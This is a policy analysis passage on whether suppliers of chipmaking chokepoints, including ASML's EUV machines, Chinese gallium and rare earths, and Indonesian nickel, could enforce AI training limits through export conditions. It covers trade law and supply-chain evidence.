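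Technical thresholds only roughly separate AI chips from other chips. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. American guidance used to treat a product as suspicious if it had both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which laptops don't use. The Bureau later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits.

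This affects which penalties a holder can credibly threaten. If ASML stopped servicing TSMC's machines because one developer had trained too large a model, phone makers around the world would lose their processors too. Few governments would tolerate that for long. Penalizing the designer or cloud company that broke its promise would do far less harm to others, so ASML has good reason to leave most enforcement to companies further down the chain.

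Memory is even harder to target. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, prices for consumer devices and servers would rise if the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC suddenly lost ASML's machines and servicing. Memory prices had already risen about 90% in one quarter. Neither company is a significant supplier of high-bandwidth memory, so most of the harm would fall on buyers who have nothing to do with frontier AI.

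### Chips that leave the chain

A developer that obtains chips through diversion has not signed any agreement. The Bureau acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had not entirely prevented diversion. In a 2026 rule, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers risky, and threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other measures. Sellers can earn a lot from diversion. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips.

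Stricter compute limits require more complete chip tracking, because fewer diverted chips are enough to breach them. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips to compete at the frontier, and a registry should reveal a shortfall that large. But a few hundred missing chips are enough to breach a limit of 10²⁴ operations.

### Dutch, European and Japanese law

A government would first need the power to refuse an export. According to CSIS, the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose their own controls on goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). If that were right, any new control would need consensus among the arrangement's members, which include Russia.

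European law contradicts this. Regulation 2021/821 contains a common list of controlled goods, Annex I, which incorporates the Wassenaar list. Article 9 also lets a member state ban exports of dual-use goods that are not on the common list, or require a license for them, for reasons of public security or human rights, as Hughes Hubbard's *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters Into Force* explains. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) shows that 19 of the 27 member states, including the Netherlands, have used this power. Germany's national list covers certain chip-etching machines and electron microscopes for imaging chips.

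The Dutch licence requirement of 2023 for immersion DUV machines was a national measure of this kind. In the same year, Japan's trade ministry required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that Wassenaar did not cover. It used the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which allows the government to require licences for the sake of international peace and security. CSIS has better support for its claim that both governments would rather act with others, since a country that acts alone loses sales and attracts retaliation.

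An EU member state can also require export licences for goods on another member state's control list. Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter Into Force* explains that, under Article 10, an exporter elsewhere in the EU needs a licence for goods on the Dutch list if its own authorities tell it that the goods may be used in ways that threaten public security or human rights. Germany could therefore support a Dutch control on lithography parts without first writing its own list, but German officials would have to choose to notify exporters.

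The Dutch government doesn't need Article 9 for EUV machines, because they are already on the common list. But a general EU licence, which the Netherlands can't change alone, covers exports of most listed goods to the United States, Japan and a few other partners. It doesn't cover exports to Taiwan or South Korea, so the Dutch could attach a condition to machines for TSMC or Samsung more easily than to machines for Intel.

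Whether AI safety counts as public security is less certain. In the *Werner* case of 1995, about a German vacuum furnace bound for Libya, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that public security includes external security and the peaceful coexistence of nations. On that reading, a government that believed uncontrolled AI could kill large numbers of people would have a serious argument. It would still have to show that the measure was proportionate. Export refusals usually concern a dangerous buyer or destination, and refusing a machine to a Taiwanese fab because of what an American developer might train several sales later goes well beyond that.

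A treaty would make Japan's legal position easier, since the same Japanese law allows export restrictions needed to carry out international agreements. ASML could also impose a condition without a government order, but it would then run into competition law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars a dominant company from making customers accept obligations unconnected to what they are buying. A limit on AI training in a contract for a lithography machine would invite a complaint under that rule. A binding government order would give ASML a much better defence.

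### Trade-law limits

Government orders must comply with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on goods. Under Article XI, members may tax exports but generally may not ban or restrict them. The EU relied on this rule in its case against Indonesia's nickel-ore ban. A licence that officials can refuse for lack of a safety commitment is almost certainly a restriction, so the government would need an exception.

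Article XX permits measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they do not discriminate unjustifiably between countries or serve as disguised protectionism. A condition that applied equally to European, American and Chinese developers would have a fair chance of meeting that proviso. Necessity would be harder to prove, because the complaining country would ask why the government had not tried something less restrictive, and the answer would depend on disputed forecasts about AI.

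Governments usually defend export controls under Article XXI, which covers essential security interests. It gives them wide discretion over what they consider necessary, but only in certain circumstances, such as when goods are supplied to armed forces or during a "war or other emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels may decide for themselves whether such an emergency exists. It described an emergency as armed conflict, severe tension or instability around a state. A race to build superintelligence might qualify if it had already brought governments close to conflict, but a general worry about future models probably would not.

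The risk of a final ruling depends on who complains. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing. The EU, Japan and China have agreed to use arbitrators instead, while the United States has not. China could therefore pursue a case against the Netherlands or Japan to a final ruling. That would take years, and the WTO does not normally award compensation for trade lost in the meantime.

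## How long would lithography and other advanced inputs stay irreplaceable?

A supplier can impose a safety condition only while buyers cannot get the input elsewhere. EUV lithography will probably stay irreplaceable well into the 2030s, because no other company is close to selling a working machine. By contrast, one chip chemical became replaceable about a year after a government threatened its supply.

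### Why nobody else makes an EUV machine

ASML shipped its first EUV machine in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. During those 13 years, ASML's machines could print patterns, but not quickly or reliably enough for a fab to profit from them.

Much of the difficulty comes from how little light reaches the wafer. Zeiss builds its mirrors from hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick, but even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of EUV light. After eleven reflections, about 2% is left (0.7¹¹ ≈ 0.02). The light source therefore has to be extremely powerful, and a slightly worse mirror would slow the machine. A rival would have to match both Zeiss's optics and the tin-droplet source made by Cymer and Trumpf.

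Skills are harder to copy than parts. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which engineers can learn only by doing it. According to @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, ASML's machines also produce data that even the fabs running them can't see (*Lithography War*, 2026). ASML uses the data to improve its next machines, so a newcomer with perfect drawings would still lack years of records of what goes wrong.

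Politics also helped ASML. After Congress cut federal funding for EUV research in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. Tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out, but ASML was allowed to join. By buying an American member of the consortium, ASML became the only lithography company with access to the US patents. Patents from the 1990s have since expired, so ASML now relies mostly on its know-how and its suppliers to keep competitors out.

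### Rivals in late 2026

Canon has spent years developing nanoimprint, which stamps a pattern into the wafer and needs no EUV light. The stamps wear out too fast because their features are so small. Dylan reports that analysts don't expect nanoimprint to replace EUV for leading chips soon.

The American start-up xLight wants to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. In December 2025 the US Commerce Department said it would invest up to $150 million in the company, but Feedbagel's *ASML's EUV Lithography Monopoly Drives Strong Financial Results and Growth* still places xLight at the laboratory stage. Its light source is meant for ASML's machines, so success would hurt Cymer but leave ASML's monopoly intact. Substrate, a San Francisco start-up working on X-ray lithography, wants to replace ASML and hopes to reach volume production in 2028.

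That would be very fast by ASML's standards. ASML began work on High-NA EUV, a version that prints finer patterns, more than ten years ago. Bits&Chips' *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year end* reports that ten of these machines are running at four customers. TSMC plans to use them in volume only around 2030, according to ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). If the only company with EUV experience needs 15 years or more to bring a new version into wide use, a start-up's three-year plan deserves scepticism.

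China has the most serious programme to replicate EUV lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

A few working chips would not end China's dependence. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history as a base rate and forecasts that Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, which implies a similar date. The chip analyst Dylan Patel is more bullish and expects fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV by 2030.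 But ASML's own EUV machines could have been called "pre-commercial" at any time from 2006 to 2019, so both EUV forecasts could be right.

A base rate from one company is weak evidence. China knows that EUV works and which technical route succeeded, has hired people who built the machines, and has a government willing to spend heavily. But ASML could buy from the best specialist suppliers anywhere, while China has to develop many of the components too. @lithos_graphein expects China to need until well after 2030, the date in some estimates, to develop even immersion DUV. Nikon already makes immersion machines that @lithos_graphein considers as good as ASML's, yet it can't get them into advanced fabs.

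### What China makes with older machines

A buyer without EUV can still make AI chips, but at higher cost. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, explains how SMIC does it for Huawei. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. For the dozen or so most demanding layers, SMIC splits the pattern into two, three or four coarser ones and prints them in turn, a technique called multipatterning. Each wafer therefore needs 1.5 to 2 times as much machine time as it would at TSMC, and each extra exposure can introduce a defect. SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of its chips may work.

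Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the roughly 90 immersion machines Chinese companies bought in 2024 could process several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. The estimate starts from a theoretical maximum, with every machine running at full speed every hour of the year. But Huawei needs only a small fraction of those wafers. Its reported target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies (the pieces of silicon that go into its accelerators). A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, so even if only one in five worked, 100,000 wafers would be enough.

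On these figures, poor yields, scarce high-bandwidth memory and packaging, and demand for the other chips that the same machines print limit Huawei more than the number of lithography machines does. If ASML stopped selling immersion machines to China tomorrow, Huawei could keep increasing its output for some time by taking machine hours from less important products.

The American Enterprise Institute puts China's output at still only 1–2% of the capacity of the American-led supply chain, and Huawei made most of its 2025 accelerators from dies that TSMC had produced before US sanctions took effect. Withholding EUV has therefore kept China far behind but has not stopped its production. That might be enough for a safety coalition that wanted to keep a non-signatory from catching up, but not for one that wanted to prevent all dangerous training.

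### New machines, servicing and remote shutdown

ASML can put pressure on a chipmaker in three ways, and the slowest is to refuse new machines. Suppose fabs have 300 machines and add 60 a year. After two years without deliveries they still have 300, when they would otherwise have had 420. They are 29% below where they expected to be, but they can print as many chips as on the day the refusal began. In general:

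shortfall = missed deliveries ÷ (installed machines + missed deliveries)

ASML's current figures make the shortfall larger. Its reported EUV sales from 2018 to 2025 add up to about 300 machines, including 48 in 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. ASML expects to ship around 65 in 2026, not counting High-NA, and plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calculates that this would mean 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

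| Two years without deliveries | Installed at the start | Missed deliveries | Expected total | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 300 | 120 | 420 | 29% |
| ASML's EUV plans, 2027–2028 | about 365 | 195 | 560 | 35% |

The result doesn't depend much on the number of machines installed. The shortfall would be 37% with 330 machines and 33% with 400. Counting machines slightly understates the loss because new ones are faster. A model due in 2027 will process 260 wafers an hour, up from 230 today.

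Chipmakers could partly make up for a refusal to deliver new EUV machines. ASML sells upgrades that make existing machines faster, and a 10% gain across 365 machines would be worth about 36 new ones. If the refusal didn't cover upgrades, chipmakers could still add a lot of capacity. Fabs could also print fewer phone chips and more AI chips. If AI chips used a quarter of the world's EUV capacity, chipmakers could double AI output without any new machines, although phones and laptops would become scarce. A refusal to deliver would therefore slow AI only after several years, unless governments also stopped fabs from shifting their capacity.

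Demand for ASML's machines is strong for now. It will exceed the company's planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Morningstar describes the added capacity for 2027 as almost fully booked, with customers making down payments. ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders.

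This backlog makes it cheaper for ASML to turn away a single customer. If Samsung rejected a safety condition and TSMC accepted it, ASML could sell TSMC the machines Samsung had ordered and lose almost nothing. The threat is much weaker if all the large chipmakers refuse together, because there are only a handful of them. Adding a condition to existing orders would also break ASML's contracts, unless a government required it.

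Refusing service and parts would work faster and would reduce fabs' current production capacity. The American Enterprise Institute says that immersion DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts 2025 revenue from servicing and upgrades at €8.2 billion.

Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows how quickly machines would fail without ASML's support. For illustration, if a fifth of the machines still working stopped every six months, about 234 of 365 would be running after a year, a fall of 36%. Two years without deliveries would cause about the same shortfall, but losing support would cause it in one year and would reduce existing chip production.

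Dependence on servicing also limits diversion. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that American officials told ASML in June 2026 they were worried that an EUV machine had reached China. The rumour drew ridicule, according to *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026). Even if Chinese engineers couldn't have kept the machine running, it would have given them valuable parts.

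Remote shutdown could take effect immediately. In May 2024, Bloomberg's sources said ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could disable its EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) adds that the shutdown would use the same channel as servicing and updates. The companies did not comment officially, and it is unclear from the reports whether ASML could switch a machine back on. The assurance also concerned an invasion, and far fewer people would object to losing the machines then than in a dispute over one developer's model.

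A fab that expected a shutdown could disconnect its machines, though they would then miss updates. ASML might not need to shut them down remotely anyway. Frans-Paul van der Putten, a researcher at the Dutch institute Clingendael, said the machines don't work without ASML's maintenance (Aafke, 2024, *How power politics and morality issues invaded ASML's boardroom*). If so, ASML would only have to stop sending engineers. That would be slower, but it would give both sides time to negotiate before production collapsed.

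### Japan and South Korea, 2019

A dispute between Japan and South Korea offers the best measurements of how buyers of chip materials respond to a threat. On 4 July 2019, Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use for etching and cleaning; photoresist for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used in flexible displays. Exporters had previously used general licences that lasted for years. Under the new rule, each application could take 90 days. Japan said South Korea's export controls were too weak, but South Korea saw the measure as retaliation for court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

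Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero that August. Japanese officials soon began approving licences, and South Korean fabs kept running on stocks and the shipments that got through. But the fabs' owners had seen how much they depended on Japan, and within months South Korean companies started to supply high-purity hydrogen fluoride. By mid-2020 these companies were making both the liquid and the gas.

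| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | about 42% | about 8% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | about 45% | about 33% |
| Photoresist | about 93% | about 77% |

These South Korean trade figures cover all photoresist, not only the EUV grades that Japan restricted, and they probably overstate how much of it South Korea replaced. Some of the photoresist that stopped coming from Japan came from Belgium instead, where the Japanese company JSR makes it in a joint venture. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, another Japanese producer, has a plant in South Korea. Buyers had made their supply harder for the Japanese government to restrict, but they still depended on Japanese companies. Samsung approved an EUV photoresist from the South Korean firm Dongjin Semichem in 2021, but Japanese firms kept most of the market.

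Hydrogen fluoride was easier to replace because other companies already knew how to make it. They needed to make it purer and persuade cautious fabs to test it, and Japan's restrictions gave the fabs a reason to do so. By the time Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, its producers had lost most of their South Korean sales of hydrogen fluoride, and Japan had won no lasting political concession. South Korea also became more dependent on China, which supplies much of the raw material.

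Japan never cut off photoresist for long, so the case can't show whether South Korea could have replaced it in an emergency. But it suggests that buyers start looking for alternatives when supply is threatened, before it stops. A coalition that announced a safety condition would set off the same search, even if every chipmaker agreed to the condition.

### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

ASML makes a similar argument about China. In November 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued for keeping China behind by a "generation gap". China could buy older machines but not the best ones, so it would have less reason to build its own. The month before, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would speed up China's development of competing machines (according to Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*,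 an article in Chinese state media that cites Reuters). The bill would ban sales of immersion machines to China, and the Senate's version would also end their servicing.

Fouquet has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though probably a smaller one than ASML's sales in China suggest. *Les ventes d'ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (Rochefort, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales, or roughly €9 billion, and that its sales there more than doubled in a single quarter. But ASML can't make enough immersion machines for everyone, so other customers would buy at least some of the machines that China could not. Losing China would hurt ASML much more once the AI boom slows.

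@lithos_graphein, who doesn't speak for ASML, argues that continued sales could protect its monopoly. A new toolmaker needs an advanced fab that will run its unreliable early machines for years and report every fault. No fab wants to do that while it can buy from ASML, which is what has kept Nikon out. A ban would force SMIC to help a Chinese toolmaker. The 2019 case supports this, since South Korean fabs seriously tested domestic hydrogen fluoride only after Japan restricted their supply.

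@lithos_graphein worries even more about ASML ending service. China has an estimated 350 immersion machines, worth over $25 billion. If ASML stopped servicing them, Chinese engineers could take over maintenance, copy the parts and collect the machine data that ASML now keeps to itself. By this estimate a machine costs about $70 million, so China can already afford to take one apart. The argument therefore depends on the data, and on whether Chinese engineers could learn from it without ASML's help.

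Fedasiuk and Torres draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that without limits on servicing, China could keep its immersion machines running indefinitely, which would undermine every other restriction. They also want the United States and its allies to restrict machines based on what they can do, regardless of what the buyer says it will make, and to deny any application to export advanced lithography to China by default. They accept that China would probably retaliate and that ASML would lose revenue.

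The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Ending service would probably reduce China's chip output within a year or two, while the benefit to Chinese toolmakers would take much longer to appear. Someone who thinks the next three years will decide who controls advanced AI should prefer to cut China off. If the contest lasts for decades, Fouquet's gap looks better. Fouquet's argument also depends on how much harder China can try. In 2024 China announced a third round of state investment in its chip industry, worth €47.8 billion, so a further restriction would add to an effort already under way. I expect this to weaken his argument most for EUV, where China has had no access to lose.

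Besides providing leverage, a concentrated supply chain makes limits on AI training easier to verify. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments that later decide they must restrain AI could find they no longer can. A training limit requires tracking new chips, which is feasible because so few plants make them. If many countries had their own lithography machines and fabs, inspectors would have far more sites to watch, some of them in countries that refused inspection. Barnett therefore calls the concentration "a governance asset" and wants governments to protect it now, because nobody will be able to tell in advance when it is too late.

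Barnett and Fouquet both want the number of suppliers to stay small but disagree about how to achieve this. Barnett supports export controls on chipmaking equipment and would, at a minimum, let the equipment spread only to countries likely to accept verification later. Fouquet would keep supplying China with older machines so that it doesn't develop its own. Their disagreement depends on how much export controls might speed up the development of a Chinese supply chain, which Barnett doesn't work out.

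A safety condition should encourage substitutes less than a ban would, because a chipmaker that accepts the condition has less need of a Chinese or American alternative. But the chipmaker may fear that the terms will become stricter, and its government may dislike depending on foreign approval. Dylan reports that some American officials hesitated to extend US controls to Dutch machines because allies might respond by designing out American parts, which would weaken US leverage.

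A coalition could offer China EUV machines in return for verified limits on training. It can't threaten to withhold them, because China has never been allowed to buy them. Washington would almost certainly object to the offer. If the agreement failed, the machines would remain in China, although they would still need ASML's engineers.

The longer the condition has to last, the more the erosion of the monopoly matters. If Low and colleagues are right, a coalition that began refusing EUV machines in 2027 would have around ten years before China could replace them at scale, though the refusal would do little to reduce the supply of AI chips in the first two or three. That could be long enough for a temporary moratorium while governments negotiated a treaty. A permanent limit would have to outlast the monopoly, so its supporters would need the treaty in force before the monopoly ended.

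## Could producers of critical minerals or nickel do the same?

China could probably attach a condition to its supply of gallium or heavy rare earths and keep refused buyers short of them for a few years. Indonesia couldn't do this with nickel, even though it mines two-thirds of the world's supply, because chips and data centres need so little nickel that small producers elsewhere could meet the demand.

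### What the metals do

The circuits of an AI processor are silicon, and gallium is mostly used in the parts around it. Gallium nitride switches the current in power supplies, and gallium arsenide lasers send data between servers. Chips of all kinds account for 73% of the gallium that American companies use, and lasers, LEDs and similar devices account for another 26%, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Many of these parts end up in telecommunications and defence equipment, so AI's share is much smaller than these figures. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) puts data centres' gallium demand in 2030 at up to 10% of today's supply.

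Chipmakers add a little germanium to silicon to make some transistors faster. The metal also goes into the glass of optical fibres, where it has few good substitutes.

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Magnets containing neodymium drive the motors that position wafers in a fab, and adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets strong when hot. Both are heavy rare earths, which are scarcer than the light ones. Some deposition tools make films by knocking atoms off a block of metal called a sputtering target, and some targets contain scandium, yttrium or other rare earths. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, citing IEA figures, puts data centres' demand for rare earths in 2030 at 3% of the 2024 total.

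Nickel forms thin electrical contacts in some chips and plates the connections on circuit boards. Fabs also contain a lot of stainless steel, which is what most nickel is used to make. The USGS report *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) says that steel and other alloys account for more than 85% of US nickel use. Nobody seems to publish a figure for AI, but a generous guess of 1% of world output would be 39,000 tonnes a year.

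### A test for a withheld metal

Suppose a coalition controls a share *m* of world supply and refuses to serve buyers who use a share *s*. Other producers make the remaining 1 − *m*. The coalition still sells to everyone else, so those customers can buy from it and leave all the other producers' metal to the refused buyers. The refused buyers must therefore go short only if:

m > 1 − s

When that is true, the smallest shortfall they can face, as a fraction of their needs, is:

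shortfall = 1 − (1 − m) ÷ s

For example, if a coalition with 80% of supply refuses to sell to buyers who use 10% of the metal, those buyers can get everything they need from the producers of the other 20%, probably at a somewhat higher price. If the refused buyers use 30%, the other producers can cover only two-thirds of their needs.

The test assumes that the other producers make the right grade and are willing to sell to buyers who have been refused. It also leaves out stockpiles and resale. The table applies the test to current shares, using an assumed 99% for heavy rare earths.

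| Supplier and metal | m | Refused buyers | s | Smallest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, nickel | 67% | Chipmakers and data centres | under 1% | none |
| Indonesia, nickel | 67% | United States | about 2% | none |
| Indonesia, nickel | 67% | China | about 65% | 49% |
| China, gallium | 99% | United States | about 2% | 53% |
| China, gallium | 99% | Data centres in 2030 | up to 10% | up to 90% |
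| China, all magnet rare earths | 90% | Data centres in 2030 | about 3% | none |
| China, heavy rare earths | 99% | Data centres in 2030 | about 3% | 67% |

Nickel producers would lack leverage even if more of them joined Indonesia. If every producer that Stewart lists by name did so, the unlisted countries would still mine 290,000 tonnes, which is about 7% of the world total and several times what chips and data centres could plausibly use.

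Indonesia could seriously hurt only a very large buyer, most obviously China. Stainless Steel World's *The world nickel market in 2025 and 2026* puts China's share of primary nickel use at more than 65%. But refusing to sell nickel to China would mainly stop Chinese steel mills, and many of the smelters that Indonesia would have to close belong to Chinese companies.

Gallium passes the test because China makes almost all of it. In 2025, China produced about 900 tonnes, Japan and Russia together produced about nine, and the United States used 19.

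For rare earths, the answer depends on the small share refined outside China. China refines more than 90% of magnet rare earths, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. If its share were exactly 90%, other producers could supply three times what data centres need. Supply of heavy rare earths is more concentrated, and Laurens's *Rewriting the rules* notes that the EU gets all of its supply from China. If new refineries elsewhere cut China's share of heavy rare earths from 99% to 96%, the shortfall in the table would disappear.

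### Stocks, scrap and substitutes

Buyers who expect a cutoff can stockpile gallium cheaply. American companies held 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks. At that year's import price of $580 a kilogram, five years' supply would cost about $55 million, less than one immersion lithography machine. Buying that much at once would push up the price, but if a coalition spent a year negotiating its condition in public, buyers could spread their purchases over that time. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total.

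Recycling helps much less with gallium than with nickel. A plant in New York recovers gallium from factory waste, but no American company recovers it from discarded products. Scrap supplies about 60% of the nickel that Americans use.

Gallium's leverage is also limited because producers outside China could make about 120 tonnes a year with existing plants, most of them idle in countries such as Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan. That is enough to meet all the data-centre demand the IEA expects in 2030. Nobody has to open a mine, because refineries can recover gallium while turning bauxite into the raw material for aluminium. Bauxite contains far more gallium than anyone currently recovers, so the usual limit is recovery equipment, even though the IEA warns that supply of such by-products responds weakly to price, since no one makes more aluminium just to get gallium. Very pure gallium is harder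 to produce because there are only one or two specialised equipment suppliers outside China.

Data centres could also manage with less gallium. Silicon parts can do much of what gallium nitride does in power supplies, though they waste more electricity, and indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some lasers. Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium in many defence uses, so a refusal to supply it would threaten armies more than AI developers.

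Rare earths would take longer to replace. The IEA estimates that diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would require about $60 billion over ten years. Planned projects outside China could mine nearly 50,000 tonnes a year by 2035, but refine less than 40,000 and turn only about 18,000 into metals, alloys and magnets. A refinery outside China costs 20% to 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Buyers could afford this, since tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, but they have had no reason to pay more while Chinese supply was cheap and reliable.

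### What happened when China restricted exports

China has several times given buyers reason to find other suppliers. After it stopped rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan's reliance on Chinese supply fell from 90% to 60% within three years, according to Laurens.

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. The USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that the price of gallium within China had risen to $420 a kilogram by October 2024, as stocks elsewhere ran down. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

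The gallium ban had surprisingly little effect on the quantities American companies could buy:

| United States, gallium | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Metal imports | 11 tonnes | 25 tonnes |
| Consumption | 18.7 tonnes | 19 tonnes |
| Stocks at year end | 3.4 tonnes | 3.4 tonnes |
| Average import price per kilogram | $439 | $580 |

China did not lift the ban until November 2025, so the ban was in force for most of the year in which imports more than doubled. The most likely explanation is that other countries resold Chinese gallium. From 2021 to 2024, Canada and Germany supplied 44% of American gallium imports, though neither currently produces primary gallium. They can refine or recycle gallium produced elsewhere, and most of the world's gallium comes from China.

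The test can take account of this. If a share *r* of the coalition's output reaches refused buyers through third parties, they go short only when:

m × (1 − r) > 1 − s

An *r* of only about 1.1% would have closed the American gap in gallium, so to keep it open, Chinese officials had to hold diversion below one kilogram in every 90 produced. China tried to prevent resale. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2024 announcement threatened to hold anyone in any country accountable for passing restricted Chinese goods to American buyers. But refined metal is hard to trace, and resellers willing to take the risk could profit from the higher American price.

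The licences for heavy rare earths did far more damage. In April 2025 China imposed them on exports of seven elements, including dysprosium and terbium, to every country. Some carmakers cut or stopped production. Licensing all exports puts every foreign buyer at risk, so *s* becomes the whole world outside China, and no unrestricted country can resell to the others.

By spring 2026, European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium. China makes only about 60% of the world's germanium, which is too little to cut off one buyer who needs a modest amount, but enough to cause a shortage when its exports to everyone slow down.

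### The chip and AI clause of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 China announced rules that resembled a safety condition much more closely. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) covered certain heavy rare earths, and magnets and sputtering targets containing them. Like the American foreign direct product rule, it also applied to goods made abroad. A foreign exporter would need a Chinese permit if listed rare earths from China made up at least 0.1% of an item's value, or if the item's producers had used certain Chinese processing technology.

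The notice told officials to refuse applications for military uses in principle. For three other groups of uses, it promised a decision case by case:

- developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers
- making the equipment, testing tools or materials for such chips
- research and development of AI with potential military uses

A German company sending ASML a motor with Chinese dysprosium in its magnets could therefore have needed permission from Beijing. Shipping the whole lithography machine would be less likely to require permission, because a $70 million machine would have to contain $70,000 worth of the listed metals to reach the 0.1% threshold.

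The notice also contained a flow-down clause. Exporters had to give each buyer a declaration of how much controlled Chinese material the item contained. The buyer needed its own permit to re-export the item and had to give the next customer a new declaration. A safety coalition could copy this form almost unchanged.

But the declaration included no promise about AI. The notice didn't mention testing, limits on training or the risk of losing control of a model, and it gave no criteria for approving a case. Geopolitechs observes that the chip thresholds closely match those in American controls on China, which suggests retaliation more than concern about AI. The commerce ministry did claim a wider purpose, and its spokesperson, quoted in China Daily, cited international peace and non-proliferation.

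The IEA estimated that full enforcement could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of everything made further down the supply chain, so it measures exposure rather than probable loss. The rules for foreign-made goods were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them for a year in November, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. Nobody has seen how officials would handle an application from an AI company.

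When the one-year suspensions were due to expire, China extended each by about two months, so American buyers kept their access. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause on the October rules to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Two weeks later it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that the ban on supplying American military users remains in force. The April 2025 licensing requirements also remain, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

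### Would Beijing ask for safety?

Chinese leaders have some reason to want a limit on frontier training. Chinese companies have far fewer advanced chips than their American competitors, so a limit that applied to both would set the United States back more. Chinese leaders may also fear an American superintelligence as much as middle powers do. They already have the licensing system and use the language of non-proliferation, and they control metals that no democratic coalition could withhold at scale.

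However, foreign governments would take a limit seriously only if it also bound Chinese developers. MIRI's proposed threshold would stop DeepSeek from repeating a training run it has already completed. The Chinese government would need to admit inspectors to its data centres, and the US government would probably dismiss anything less as an attempt to slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up.

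China has also shown that it prefers to ask for economic concessions. It suspended the October rules about a month after announcing them, as part of a deal on tariffs and trade. Access to advanced chips would be a more natural demand than a pause, because it would help Chinese industry immediately. Laurens cites research finding that most Chinese mineral policies serve domestic priorities and that few aim to disrupt foreign supply.

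A unilateral safety condition from Beijing therefore seems unlikely. Minerals would be more useful within an agreement between China and the United States. If American developers broke a shared training limit, China could restore its export controls as a penalty, without depending on American enforcement. This would work best for metals that require a Chinese export licence for every destination, since the 2024 ban shows how easily a small buyer can get round a restriction aimed only at it.

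### How Indonesia attached a condition to nickel

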